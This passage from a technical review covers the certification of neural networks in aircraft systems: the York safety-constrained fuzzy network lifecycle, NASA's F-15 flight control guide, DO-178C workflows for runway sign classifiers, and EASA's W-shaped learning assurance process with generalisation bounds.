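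A translation algorithm inserts the rules into the network by creating the corresponding nodes and weights. In a preliminary system safety assessment, a software tool compared the network's settings with the limits and found several faults. Kurd and Kelly used these faults to direct the training towards the regions that needed it, including the gap in the middle.

During dynamic learning, the network can change its structure, add rules and adjust its numerical values. Kurd and Kelly trained it for 50 passes through 91 samples of the conventional schedule and limited it to four rules so that people could still read them. They did not enforce the safety limits during this stage, because a network that starts outside the limits may need to change freely before it can meet them. Training had to continue until the error was small enough and the safety check found no violations. The network added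 two rules, for medium and high speeds.

The developers extracted all four rules. At this point in the lifecycle, experts can correct a rule by hand or write a new one to prevent a hazard. A second functional hazard analysis is also necessary, because nobody has yet set limits for rules that the network discovered by itself. Kurd and Kelly arrived at these limits:

| Rule | Limits of the speed range | Permitted vane angle | Permitted change as speed rises |
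|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.9–77% | 25.3–32° | None |
| Medium | 70–83% | 17–30° | Fall of 1–2° per percentage point |
| High | 80–91% | 9.87–20° | Fall of 1–2° per percentage point |
| Very high | 88–115.1% | 9.87–15° | None |

The conventional schedule falls by 22° over 13 percentage points, about 1.7° per point, so its slope is within the limits for the two middle rules. When Kurd and Kelly checked the network again in a system safety assessment, the new rules violated some of the new limits. They returned to dynamic learning and repeated the check until no violations remained.

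The network then moves to static learning, which can continue after certification. It may adjust the numbers in its rules but not change its structure. For each training sample, the algorithm adjusts a temporary copy of the network and checks the copy against every limit. If the copy complies, it replaces the working version. Otherwise the algorithm rejects the change and keeps the sample to try again later with a smaller adjustment. Developers can extract the rules at any time to see what has changed.

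### Results on the engine model

Kurd and Kelly tested static learning with four sets of 91 samples. One set represented the conventional schedule, and another represented a schedule they had tuned by hand for more thrust. A third contained hazardous data that violated all the safety requirements. The fourth combined hazardous data with adjustments so large that the learning became unstable. After each set, they ran the engine through a severe acceleration and deceleration.

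| Measure | Limit | Conventional | Tuned for thrust | Hazardous | Hazardous and unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-pressure surge margin | At least 5% | 6.96% | 5.19% | 7.39% | 5.17% |
| Low-pressure surge margin | At least 5% | 10.6% | 9.5% | 10.51% | 9.48% |
| Turbine blade temperature | At most 1,713 °C | 1,558 °C | 1,559 °C | 1,544 °C | 1,559 °C |
| High-pressure shaft speed | At most 101% | 100.5% | 100.5% | 100.6% | 100.5% |
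| Low-pressure shaft speed | At most 101% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 89.29% | 91.9% |

The engine stayed within all five limits every time. The tuned schedule raised average thrust from 20.1 to 21.3 kilonewtons, or about 6 per cent, but used up most of the spare surge margin. The high-pressure compressor's surge margin fell from 1.96 to 0.19 percentage points above its limit.

The runs with hazardous data are the best evidence for the method, because they show that bad training data could not push the network past its limits. This protection would be valuable in service, where nobody reviews each sample before the network learns from it. Kurd and Kelly also suggested logging the rejected changes, since frequent rejections could reveal poor data or a failing actuator.

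The study gives less support to the claim that developers need readable rules to get this protection. Because there is only one input, they could list the permitted angles and slopes for each speed and use a conventional program to keep any network's output within those limits. Kurd and Kelly argued that external monitors make little provision for functions that adapt, but they did not test one against their network.

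The results also come from a simulation of an engine in good condition, using a model with intentional inaccuracies. Kurd and Kelly warned that their limits did not represent a real engine. They assumed that the speed signal was free of hazards, so the study did not test G4, the criterion on faulty inputs. They saw choosing the safety requirements as the one major difficulty in the lifecycle, and considered it no different from choosing them for a conventional controller.

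### Certifying a partial function

The rules in a finished network may still cover only part of what its designers wanted. The York group argued that developers often cannot establish whether a network has learned the whole target function. They proposed that an authority could certify the network on a "partial-but-safe" basis if the developers had identified and dealt with every hazard in the function it does perform.

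This usefully separates safety from performance. The network trained on the conventional schedule produced less thrust than it could have, which costs money but endangers nobody. The approach is also stricter than Peterson's proposal to write the full specification after training, because the hazard analysis sets limits that do not depend on how the network turned out.

This approach works less well where doing nothing is dangerous. In the engine, the absence of a vane angle was a hazard, so Kurd and Kelly required the rules to cover every speed in the valid range. "Partial" could therefore mean a less efficient schedule but not one with gaps. A landing-gear warning that recognised only some runways would stay silent over the others, which is the most important failure to prevent in that system. Developers would have to show that the network recognised nearly all runways, which brings back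 the problem of specifying the function completely.

The argument also depends on having found all the hazards. Kurd and Kelly acknowledged that this is hard to show even for conventional software, which engineers can read in full.

### Where readable rules run out

Every hazard analysis after the first needs rules that people can read. The method calls for one rule for each combination of fuzzy sets, so the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With four sets per input, one input needs four rules, five need 1,024 and ten need more than a million. A small greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and even with only two sets per pixel, "dark" and "bright", the number of rules would have more than 3,000 digits.

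Using fewer rules would not solve the problem for images, because a single pixel's brightness reveals almost nothing about whether a runway is present, so an expert could not judge whether a rule about that pixel was hazardous. The York group suggested that developers of image-processing networks could keep the same lifecycle but replace the rules with other building blocks, such as image filters. An engineer can understand a filter that detects edges, but the hazard would usually lie in how the network combines many such filters, and analysts would need a readable account of that too. York's later method, AMLAS, does not require the network to contain readable rules.

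Kurd, Kelly and colleagues reported in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in ‘Intelligent’ Aero-Engine Control* that safety engineers could not practically determine these limits for controllers with several inputs. Engineers also could not treat each adaptive controller in an engine separately, because changing one variable disturbs others.

Fixed limits can also become wrong during a flight. In an example from the same paper, the engine normally has to keep a surge margin of 6.6 per cent, but a pilot trying to avoid a collision may need so much thrust that 1 per cent is acceptable. A controller held to the normal limit would withhold that thrust. Kurd and colleagues proposed a system that would reassess the risks in flight and set new limits as conditions changed. It would need a highly accurate engine model and reliable predictions, and they said much work remained.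 An assessor would then have to judge the software that sets the limits as well as the network that learns within them.

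## Keeping the conventional software life cycle and adding checks

Other developers have kept the existing software standard and added checks wherever a network differs from ordinary code, without changing the network to make it analysable as the York group did. This lets them use a standard that assessors already know, rather than wait for a new one. Johann Schumann, a computer scientist at NASA's Ames Research Center, worked on two such proposals: a 2002 guide for an experimental F-15 and, two decades later, a workflow for civil equipment whose failure would have only minor effects.

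### NASA's guide for the F-15

NASA designed its Intelligent Flight Control System to keep an aircraft controllable after damage such as a jammed rudder. According to Mackall and colleagues, major flight control failures had killed more than 1,100 people in 30 years. The controller uses the aircraft's stability derivatives, numbers that describe, for example, how strongly the nose pitches when the tail surfaces move. Damage changes these numbers. One neural network, trained beforehand on wind-tunnel data, supplies the values for a healthy aircraft. A conventional program estimates the current values from the sensors, and a second network learns the difference between the two sets of values during flight. The controller uses the corrected values to recalculate its settings ten times a second.

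Mackall and colleagues kept NASA's usual life cycle and added work on the networks to each phase.

| Phase | What developers add | What verifiers check |
|---|---|---|
| System requirements and architecture | A specification of the network and its links to other systems | The requirements are feasible and testable |
| Software requirements | Network type, learning algorithm, inputs, outputs, acceptable error and training data | The stopping criteria are accurate, the training data covers every relevant variable, and loading a reused network leaves its weights unchanged |
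| Design | Numbers of layers and nodes, and details of the algorithm | Output ranges, sensitivity, scaling, training-set size and the progress of training |
| Coding | The network's code, in modules | Each module passes tests based on its requirements and on its internal logic |
| Integration | Interfaces with the flight control system | Data reaches each network in the right form |
| Qualification testing | Tests on simulators and the aircraft | The aircraft stays stable, the computer keeps up, and pilots can cope with failures |

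The check on loaded weights guarded against copying errors. These were a realistic risk because the F-15 project reused a network from earlier work, and versions of it existed in Ada, C, Matlab and Simulink.

Engineers use the design checks to find faults that a good average score can hide. Training may stop when the error falls below a target, after a set number of iterations, or when learning stalls. A stalled network may be stuck at a local minimum, where every small change to the weights increases the error even though a better set of weights exists elsewhere, so engineers monitor the learning curve. They also record the largest error, because the average can be low even if the network has not learned the whole range of flight conditions.

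Poor scaling can also make a badly trained network look fully trained. If one input runs from 0 to 0.5 and another from 0 to 100,000, the computed error may round to zero. Mackall and colleagues give the rule *N* = *W*/*e* for the size of the training set, where *W* is the number of weights and *e* is the permitted error. A network with 200 weights and a permitted error of 1 per cent would need 20,000 examples.

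Sensitivity analysis measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and engineers use it to look for jumps between training points. In one sample, the training data gives a derivative at sideslip angles of 0°, 2°, 5° and 7.5°, and the test data at 1°, 3.5° and 6.25°. Each expected test value is the average of the two training values on either side. With this table and a rule for filling its gaps, the engineers could calculate the right answer for any input and compare it with the network's output. The guide works well for the pre-trained network mainly because its designers had this detailed specification, which a runway detector lacks.

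A sample specification in the guide sets seemingly loose limits of 15 per cent for the largest error and 5 per cent for the average. The engineers also had to double and halve three of the most important derivatives and show that the aircraft still flew acceptably. Unlike the error limits, this test relates the network's errors to the aircraft's behaviour.

The network covered only altitudes from 5,000 to 50,000 feet. Outside that range, the software substituted the nearest limit, so an aircraft at 3,000 feet would get the values for 5,000. The training data left out the landing configuration. NASA had flown the network only under its rules for experimental vehicles, and the specification contained only some of the information needed for NASA's strictest class, manned flight vehicles.

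### The network that learns in flight

Mackall and colleagues acknowledged that they did not cover the learning network comprehensively. They suggested comparing versions of its software, inspecting graphs of its output, testing each module and measuring how long the network takes to adapt. Such checks can show that programmers coded the learning algorithm correctly, but not that the network will learn the right values, because it learns them only in flight.

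The F-15 team also planned a Lyapunov proof, a standard way to show that a system is stable. Engineers look for a function that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. If they find one, the system must keep moving towards the desired state. Such a proof covers many possible sets of weights, but it depends on assumptions about how the aircraft behaves that may not hold after damage.

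In *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues say that developers of a learning controller would have to prove that the learning settles on an answer, does so repeatably and fast enough, and stays stable. If the controller is flying a damaged aircraft, the learning may have only a few seconds to settle. Under DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, software must also behave in service as it did in testing.

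Learning software can meet that condition in principle, because it gives the same results from the same inputs and starting point. But a pilot may switch on or restart the controller in mid-flight from an untested starting point, and the learning may then settle on a different local minimum. Learning can also go wrong once the aircraft is flying well, because the commands then hardly change and the algorithm may begin to learn from sensor noise. Engineers can pause the learning or add small disturbances to the commands, but Jacklin and colleagues consider such fixes very difficult to verify.

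They also advise designers to ask whether the system needs learning at all. One alternative is gain scheduling, in which engineers calculate settings beforehand for a fixed set of flight conditions and the computer selects among them. This works for foreseeable conditions but may not work for unexpected damage, the problem that prompted the F-15 project. Kurd and Kelly's limits on each rule were another way to keep in-flight learning within bounds, though only for small networks.

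### Moving training out of the software process

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel considered only frozen models in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2021). They wanted to satisfy DO-178C as it stood because a new standard might take many years. Schumann said in a 2022 talk that ML systems had no recognised means of compliance, even at low criticality.

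Dmitriev and colleagues take their solution from model-based development, in which engineers specify a function as an executable model, often a block diagram, instead of in text. Under DO-331, a supplement to DO-178C, system engineers can give a finished model to the software team, who treat it as low-level requirements and write code from it. Dmitriev and colleagues handle a trained network the same way. System engineers write requirements in ordinary text, collect the data and train the network. The software team receives the network's layers and weights and only has to code the arithmetic.

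Training then takes place before the software life cycle begins, so the software standard has no objectives for it. The text requirements become the software's high-level requirements, and the trained network becomes its low-level requirements. The table shows how this arrangement affects the standard's objectives.

| DO-178C objective | Level D | Level C and above |
|---|---|---|
| Write high-level requirements and check that they are accurate and consistent | Ordinary review | Ordinary review |
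| Test the program against them with normal and abnormal inputs | Ordinary testing | Ordinary testing |
| Load the program and show that it works on the target computer | Ordinary methods | Ordinary methods |
| Plan the work, control versions and assure quality | Ordinary methods, with care over large data sets | The same |
| Show that low-level requirements are accurate and comply with the high-level ones | Not required | Substitute: test the network on data, because nobody can review its weights |
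| Trace low-level requirements to high-level ones | Not required | No workable method |
| Show that tests cover the low-level requirements | Not required | No workable method |
| Measure structural coverage of the code | Not required | Easy to achieve but uninformative |

The argument works at level D because the only objectives a neural network cannot meet concern low-level requirements or code structure, and level D has no such objectives. An assessor at that level examines the program almost entirely from the outside. The applicant must still describe the special problems of machine learning in the plans, which fits the FAA's practice of settling such matters project by project.

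The classification of a network's weights under DO-178C is critical. A file of weights looks much like a parameter file, which changes a program's behaviour without changing its code. Developers must verify all the behaviour that a parameter file produces, even at level D, and nobody could do that for a large network. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore treat the weights as part of the design rather than as a parameter file. If an assessor disagreed and classified them as a parameter file, the applicant would face an objective it could not meet.

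The comparison with conventional software also makes the network look slightly better than it should. Nobody has to inspect the code of a conventional level D program either, but a programmer wrote each line for a purpose, whereas nobody chose the network's weights that way. Testing therefore has to provide more of the evidence that the network works as intended.

### Reading runway signs at level D

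In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel built a hypothetical runway sign classifier to try the workflow. A network finds airport signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft and puts a box around each. They described three versions. The first reads signs out to a pilot who can also see them, which justifies level D. They assigned level C to the second, which warns the crew at a "do not enter" sign and brakes if the crew does not react. The third helps to steer an autonomous aircraft and would need level B or A.

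They built the level D version. The network had to find at least 95 per cent of signs, a figure they chose arbitrarily. They called this measure precision, but the share of real signs detected is usually called recall, and false alarms do not lower it. They generated about 1,000 images in a flight simulator, selected 500, and kept 30 per cent of those for testing. They also added about 50 frames from cockpit videos. The network scored above 99 per cent on the combined test images.

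With that score, about 200 fresh, representative images would be enough to support a 95 per cent requirement. But when the network did badly in early tests, the developers studied its failures, added training images for the weak conditions, corrected faulty labels and tested again. Although this is sensible engineering, the final score came partly from adapting the network to the test, as can happen in the nested-loop model.

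Level D has eleven development and verification objectives that apply to the classifier. Dmitriev and colleagues left three out of the study, including compatibility with the target computer, because using a network changes them little. They used reviews and tests for the other eight, and sorted the test images into folders named after the requirement they tested. They also counted the training images as part of the requirements and reviewed them. This gives an assessor more to examine than the written requirements alone, but Redman and colleagues' objection that examples make an incomplete specification still applies.

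### Two networks for level C

The missing objectives apply at level C. *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) proposes making up for them with a safer architecture and extra verification, and *Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) applies this approach to the version that warns the crew. Two different networks look for signs, and a conventional program, the safety monitor, compares their answers and marks the output as invalid if they disagree. Since a mistake by one network should no longer get through, each network needs only level D for the whole system to reach level C.

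This depends on the networks making different mistakes, so the team made them as different as possible. One is YOLOv2, a fast single-stage detector with a 19-layer network, which they programmed in MATLAB and trained on images from the FlightGear simulator. The other is Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector with a 50-layer network, which they programmed in Python and trained on images from another simulator, X-Plane. Different people developed each network, and the requirements call for different hardware.

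The monitor checks that both networks report the same type of sign and that their boxes overlap. It measures overlap by dividing the area the boxes share by the total area they cover, which gives 1 for identical boxes and 0 for separate ones. The overlap averaged 0.66, and the team set the threshold at 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95 per cent of the time. Two boxes of equal size still pass when one is shifted sideways by half its width, because they share a third of their combined area.

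Requiring the two networks to agree protects the crew from false information better than it protects them from missed signs. If each network finds 99 per cent of signs and their misses are independent, both will find about 98 per cent, so the system confirms fewer signs than one network would alone. When only one network detects a sign, the monitor can report the disagreement. But if fog hides a "do not enter" sign from both, the networks agree that no sign is there, and the system gives no warning to stop the aircraft. The team measured how far the boxes differed, but the case for level C depends on how often both networks are wrong at the same time.

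Dmitriev and colleagues analysed 23 objectives that level C adds. They met 14 directly, mostly by reviewing and testing the networks, and covered four on executable code by testing the networks at model level instead of on the aircraft's computer. They counted the remaining five as justified by the architecture, but in their detailed analysis they give that justification for only four. These four concern traceability, derived low-level requirements (those that do not follow directly from a higher-level one), and the coverage of requirements and code. The architecture makes it less dangerous to leave them unmet, but does not meet them. The fifth objective is to analyse how software components exchange data and control, which they considered possible with ordinary methods but left out of the study.

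The most reusable addition is data traceability. The team labelled each image with the requirements it represents, such as an airport, a time of day or a type of weather, and a tool counted the images for each requirement. In the published count, the four times of day account for all 552 images, but fair weather, rain, fog and snow account for only 480. An assessor could see from these counts that only 48 images show snow and that the 72 missing from the weather totals need explaining.

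### Scores and failure targets

*Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) combines automated tests with manual reviews to score Air Sight, a level D system that identifies military and civilian vehicles from the air. It also covers what happens after approval, which the original workflow did not. The system must be certified again if, for example, accuracy falls below its threshold or the data changes by more than 30 per cent.

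Air Sight scored 74.7 out of 100, which the paper calls "moderate assurance" and considers adequate for level D. It earned 90 for verification and validation but only 61.5 for configuration management and 52.5 for quality assurance, which includes monitoring in service. Because the total is a weighted average, good tests can make up for poor monitoring. If quality assurance had scored zero, the total would still have been 64.2, or "limited assurance". DO-178C, by contrast, requires an applicant to satisfy every applicable objective. The scores are useful for finding weak areas but are a poor basis for approval.

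*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) addressed the arbitrary 95 per cent figure. Its example is also a system that warns pilots about "No Entry" signs, and it starts from the harm that a missed warning could do. Pilots remain responsible for seeing the sign, so a missed warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. Pai divides this limit among the possible causes, allows for two signs per flight, and arrives at a target of 2 failures in 10,000 for the ML component, a kind of figure that conventional software does not have.

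The component examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if it detects it in enough of them. Suppose it misses the sign in 10 per cent of images, independently each time. If confirmation takes six detections, it fails about 5 times in 100,000, which meets the target. Requiring seven raises the failure rate to about 5 in 10,000, which is too high. Developers can therefore use the safety target to calculate the allowable miss rate for a single image. However, the assumption of independence is doubtful. A frozen network always gives the same answer to the same image, and 12 views of one sign in the same fog are very similar, so a network that misses the sign once may well miss it every time.

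Pai's figures also show a gap in the level C study. An aircraft taxiing at 30 knots covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while braking, so the warning has to come at least 66 metres before the sign. The classifier was originally required to recognise runway signs within 75 metres, but the level C data requirements specify images taken from 10 to 16 metres away, and good results on those would not show that the crew could stop in time.

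### Why the method stops at level C

An extra network cannot raise the system's level much further. In the classifier, the architecture reduced the level of each network by one step, from C to D, where the difficult objectives do not apply. The same reduction from level B would leave each network at level C, still subject to those objectives. Levels B and A also require stricter structural coverage, which is no more informative for a network than the statement coverage required at level C. Dmitriev and colleagues listed other options for the higher levels, including neuron coverage, large numbers of simulated scenarios and alarms for unusual neuron activity, but all of them still needed evaluation.

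Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that developers have shown compatibility with conventional assurance only up to level C, and only for selected applications. They see a way to go further in collision avoidance, where a large table already lists the right advice for each situation. Even a heavily reduced version of one such table takes more than 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Developers can train a network to reproduce the table, check its answer for every entry, and store the entries it gets wrong in a small correction table. In flight, the computer checks the correction table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

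On simplified versions of the problem, the best networks reproduced at least 97 per cent of the table's entries. With its corrections, the system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. It gave the right answer at every point in the table, but that check does not cover values between points.

This method works because, as with NASA's checks on the pre-trained F-15 network, a table already specifies what the network should do. No such table exists for camera images, so developers of a vision system above level C would need evidence about the data and the training, which the European process calls learning assurance. The workflow of Dmitriev and colleagues puts the data and the training outside the software standard.

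## The European W-shaped process and learning assurance

The European process brings the data and the training into the assured life cycle. EASA developed it with Daedalean, a Swiss start-up that builds autonomous flight control software. When their first joint report came out in 2020, EASA expected the W-shaped cycle to play a key part in certifying machine learning in safety-critical systems. According to *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the first of their two projects dealt mainly with how well networks perform on data not used in training. The second, which ended in May 2021, covered the move to aircraft hardware, explainability and safety assessment. EASA has since refined the process in a series of concept papers, and Issue 2, published in March 2024, sets out each step in detail.

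EASA defines learning assurance as planned, systematic work to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The finished component must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, and generalise and withstand disturbances well enough.

The W is two Vs side by side. Developers go down the first V from requirements through data to training, then up to a test of the trained model. They go down the second V to put the model on the aircraft's hardware, then up through tests of the installed version, back to the original requirements. They can return to earlier steps, as in the nested-loop model, and the conventional parts of the system follow an ordinary V at the same time. The name "W" had already been used for two different models, the York lifecycle and one from functional safety engineering.

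| Step | Main evidence due |
|---|---|
| Requirements for the ML component | Validated requirements for safety, function, security and interfaces; the operational design domain; data quality requirements |
| Data management | Sources, labelling checks and processing steps; three data sets; checks of completeness and representativeness |
| Learning process management | Architecture, learning algorithm and loss function; acceptable levels for each measure; generalisation bounds |
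| Training | Training curves; validation results; evidence that the training is reproducible |
| Verification of the trained model | Performance on the test set; tests of stability and robustness; a check of the generalisation bounds |
| Implementation | Every conversion and optimisation, with its effect; software and hardware records under existing standards |
| Verification of the implemented model | Performance on the test set again; comparison with the trained model; tests with the real sensors |
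| Independent data and learning verification | Confirmation that the data covers the operational design domain and the tests cover the requirements |
| Verification of the requirements | A result for every requirement, with the component installed in its system |

### Assurance level and degree of automation

The amount of evidence depends partly on the assurance level. For each objective and level, EASA specifies whether applicants must meet the objective, must meet it with independence (someone other than the developer checks the work), or may decide whether to meet it.

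It also depends on the degree of automation. A level 1A system supplies information, and a level 1B system also helps the user choose what to do. Level 2 systems can act by themselves, but the user can override them at any time. A level 2A system works under the user's direction, for example by configuring the aircraft for an approach the pilot has chosen. A level 2B system makes some of the decisions and can divide tasks with the crew as circumstances change. Issue 2 does not cover level 3, where the system has full authority.

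The instructions for the steps of the W barely distinguish between these degrees of automation, which matter more for human factors. For example, EASA expects stricter measures to keep pilots from losing their skills at level 2B than at 2A. EASA treats automation and criticality as largely separate, because a display that only informs the pilot can still cause an accident if it is wrong.

EASA will at first accept ML components only at assurance levels C and D, and only at level D if the model learned from unlabelled data. It does not accept models that learn in service. Designers may not lower the assurance level of an item inside an ML component. This affects the runway sign classifier, in which two level D networks together supported a level C function. EASA allows separate ML components to have different levels, so the two networks might still be able to support the level C function if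 each were a separate component.

### Requirements for a visual landing system

EASA's example for aircraft is Daedalean's visual landing system for general aviation. Its only external sensor is a forward-looking camera. In daylight and good visibility, the system finds hard-surface runways and the pilot selects one. During the final descent, a display shows how far the aircraft is above, below or to the side of the planned glide path, as a radio-based landing system would. Neural networks do only two jobs, finding the runway in the image and working out its geometry from a cropped image. Conventional software prepares the images, tracks the runway, calculates the aircraft's position and decides whether to show the result.

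The system is at level 1A because it only provides information. However, it could contribute to hazardous failures. On the scale for large aircraft, such failures require assurance level B, which EASA does not yet accept for ML components. Rules for light aircraft often allow a lower level for the same severity, so the system may still be acceptable. Connecting it to an autopilot would make its failures more severe and increase its degree of automation.

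Engineers first describe the operational domain of the whole system, then refine it into an operational design domain for the ML component. For the landing system, the operational domain might specify hard runways, daylight and a minimum visibility. The operational design domain would add conditions relevant to a camera, such as brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The component's ranges are usually the same as the system's or narrower, though developers may widen a few if this improves the model. One range can also depend on another, so the lowest acceptable sun angle might depend on the direction of the runway. Specialists then review whether the list of parameters and ranges is correct and complete.

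This domain partly replaces the missing specification. An assessor can use it to determine that the images must include rain, for example, or that they can leave out night, but only the labelled images show what a runway looks like in rain.

The example measures runway detection using precision, the share of reported runways that are real, and recall, the share of real runways that the network reports. Suppose 5,000 test images contain a runway. If the network reports 4,950 runways and 4,900 of them are real, its precision is 4,900/4,950, or 99 per cent, and its recall is 4,900/5,000, or 98 per cent. Low precision is probably more dangerous here than low recall, because a pilot who gets no guidance can look out of the window, but guidance towards something that is not a runway could mislead. Neither figure measures whether the box around the runway is in the right place, so developers need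 another measure for that, such as the overlap used in the sign classifier.

EASA wants measures that let safety engineers conservatively estimate how often each type of failure will happen. It acknowledges that relating probabilities in machine learning to those in safety analysis is difficult. Applicants also have to list their sources of uncertainty. Some uncertainty comes from a lack of data on part of the domain, and collecting more data can reduce it. Uncertainty from other sources, such as sensor noise, remains however much data the developers collect, and safety engineers have to allow for it at system level.

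Requirements can also arise later. If developers find during training that the network fails when the sun is low, they may exclude low sun from the domain. They then have to report the change to the safety engineers, who decide what the aircraft should do in that condition. The system also needs a monitor to detect inputs outside the domain. Detecting them is fairly simple for a few numerical inputs and much harder for images, as it was for the density monitor that Nabney and colleagues proposed.

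### Data management

The data requirements cover where each image came from, who labelled it and how, its resolution, and its protection from corruption. EASA expects them to be stricter at higher assurance levels. It suggests that applicants with low-criticality systems might reuse some training or validation data in the test set, but elsewhere it wants the sets to share no data points in any safety-related application.

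Even under that stricter rule, a developer working with video could put one of two neighbouring frames in the training set and the other in the test set, because they count as different data points. The network would then be tested on near copies of its training images. Dividing the data by flight or by airport avoids this.

To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing the domain into cells and counting the examples in each. For the landing system, developers could use distance, height, sideways offset, sun angle and visibility. Dividing each parameter into ten bands gives 10⁵ = 100,000 cells, so ten images per cell would require a million in total. The count also does not cover anything that is not a parameter, such as the background, and EASA points out that nobody can list all the backgrounds that might appear in an image.

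Representativeness means that the examples occur in the right proportions. Standard statistical tests can compare the distribution of a simple property, such as brightness, with the expected one. For whole images, EASA and Daedalean suggest a discriminator, a function that estimates the probability that a data set comes from the intended distribution. Developers can check without labels that it gives high values for suitable data and low values for unsuitable data.

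Completeness and representativeness can conflict. If 1 per cent of landings take place in haze, a representative set of 10,000 images contains about 100 hazy ones, which may be too few to show how the network behaves in haze. If developers add 900 more, the overall error rate no longer reflects normal operation. They would have to report the error rate in haze separately, or weight each condition by how often it occurs in operation.

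EASA prefers real images for the test set, with synthetic ones for situations such as flight at or beyond the aircraft's limits. Developers must be able to trace every data set to its source and repeat every processing operation. They must also keep the data sets and the processing tools under version control, much as Nabney and colleagues recommended in 1997.

### From the learning plan to a tested model

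Before training, developers choose the model type, learning algorithm, loss function and method of setting the starting weights. They also set acceptable levels for performance, stability and robustness. Setting these targets before training avoids the mistake of Questar's developers, who set theirs last. If developers rely on the training software for part of their evidence, they must also qualify it by showing that it is dependable enough for that purpose.

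During training, developers must balance bias and variance. Bias is error that remains because the model is too simple. Variance is how much the result changes with the sample of training data, and it tends to be higher in complex models. Developers can estimate both by training repeatedly on different parts of the data. The estimates help them choose a model and judge whether another training run would produce a similar one.

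Developers use the test set only after training is over. The first joint report was unclear about this, and Cima and colleagues corrected it to say that developers repeat training and validation without the test set. Developers may test several finished models, but only under careful control. If they change the data or the settings because of poor test results, EASA warns that they may need a new test set.

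At this step, EASA asks for evidence of two kinds of stability in addition to an average score. The learning algorithm should produce similar models when developers change a few training examples or the random starting weights. The trained model should give similar outputs throughout its domain when its inputs change slightly, for example through camera noise. Robustness tests cover worse conditions, such as fog, snow, inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial images, which are deliberately altered to cause a mistake.

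### Putting the model on the aircraft

Engineers freeze the trained model, remove the parts needed only for training and convert it to a format that the target computer can run. They may also change the arithmetic to make it faster. Under EASA's process, any change that affects the model's behaviour goes back to the learning steps. This would apply to pruning, which removes connections, and often to quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits.

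Programmers then receive a finished network, as they do in the process of Dmitriev and colleagues, and write the code that runs it, following the existing software rules. Existing hardware rules cover many chips, but not graphics processors, which networks often run on. These processors can execute operations in a varying order and delay one another in complicated ways. EASA says they will need their own guidance, and the 2024 edition of the second joint report has an appendix about them.

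Engineers next compare the implemented model with the trained one by running the same test set and checking that any differences stay within tolerances set in advance. Then they repeat the stability and robustness tests, test the whole component on its target computer, and finally test it in its subsystem with the real camera. The last test can reveal faults that tests on stored images would miss, such as a lens that blurs more than the one used to collect the data.

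### Independent verification and the original requirements

In the next step, engineers review the earlier checks, asking again whether the domain is right, whether all three data sets meet their requirements, and whether the tests cover every requirement. EASA intends this step to increase confidence that the component has no unintended behaviour, which structural coverage cannot do for a neural network.

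One replacement is coverage of the domain. EASA asks applicants to evaluate performance for all pairs of domain parameters. The five parameters above form ten pairs, each with 10 × 10 combinations of bands, which gives 1,000 combinations in total, far more manageable than 100,000 cells. But tests that cover every pair could still miss a fault that appears only when a low sun, haze and a large sideways offset occur together, because the tests might never combine all three.

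Finally, engineers use conventional methods to verify every requirement with the component installed in its system. Throughout the process, a process assurance team checks that the developers are following their plans.

Developers who start from a model trained elsewhere must also compare its original purpose and domain with the new ones, and plan how to deactivate functions they do not need. The deactivation requirement resembles the rule against unexplained code, but it is harder to apply to a network. If a general object detector can recognise 80 kinds of object, a developer can block the outputs for 79 of them, but the weights behind those outputs may also help the detector recognise runways.

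### How many test images a bound needs

EASA asks applicants to quantify generalisation. It defines the generalisation gap as *G* = |*E*ₒᵤₜ − *E*ᵢₙ|, where *E*ᵢₙ is the error measured in development and *E*ₒᵤₜ is the expected error in operation. A generalisation bound has the form *P*(*G* < ε) > 1 − δ. For example, if ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the gap is below one percentage point with a probability of more than 95 per cent. Safety engineers can then add ε as a margin to the measured error.

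Developers can calculate such a bound from test results alone. If the *n* test samples are independent and come from the same distribution as the inputs in service, Hoeffding's inequality gives

*P*(|measured error rate − true error rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*ε²).

For 95 per cent confidence, the right-hand side must be no more than 0.05. Solving for *n* with ε = 0.01 gives

*n* ≥ ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) = 3.6889 / 0.0002, or 18,445 samples.

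If the network misses the runway in 0.5 per cent of 18,445 such images, the developers can set an upper bound of 1.5 per cent on its true miss rate. The formula does not depend on the network's size, so it works as well for very large networks as for small ones. EASA suggests using such bounds for the time being, although they require a large test set in addition to the training data.

Reducing the margin to 0.001 takes a hundred times as many samples, about 1.8 million. Sharper formulas exist for networks that make very few errors, but even with those, 10,000 results without an error would not quite confirm Pai's target for the sign warning.

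Testing several networks also increases the number of samples needed. If developers test ten networks and want the same guarantee for all of them, 2/0.05 becomes 20/0.05 and they need 29,958 samples. The guarantee holds only if they finalize all ten networks before seeing any results. It does not cover an eleventh network that they train to avoid the failures they found.

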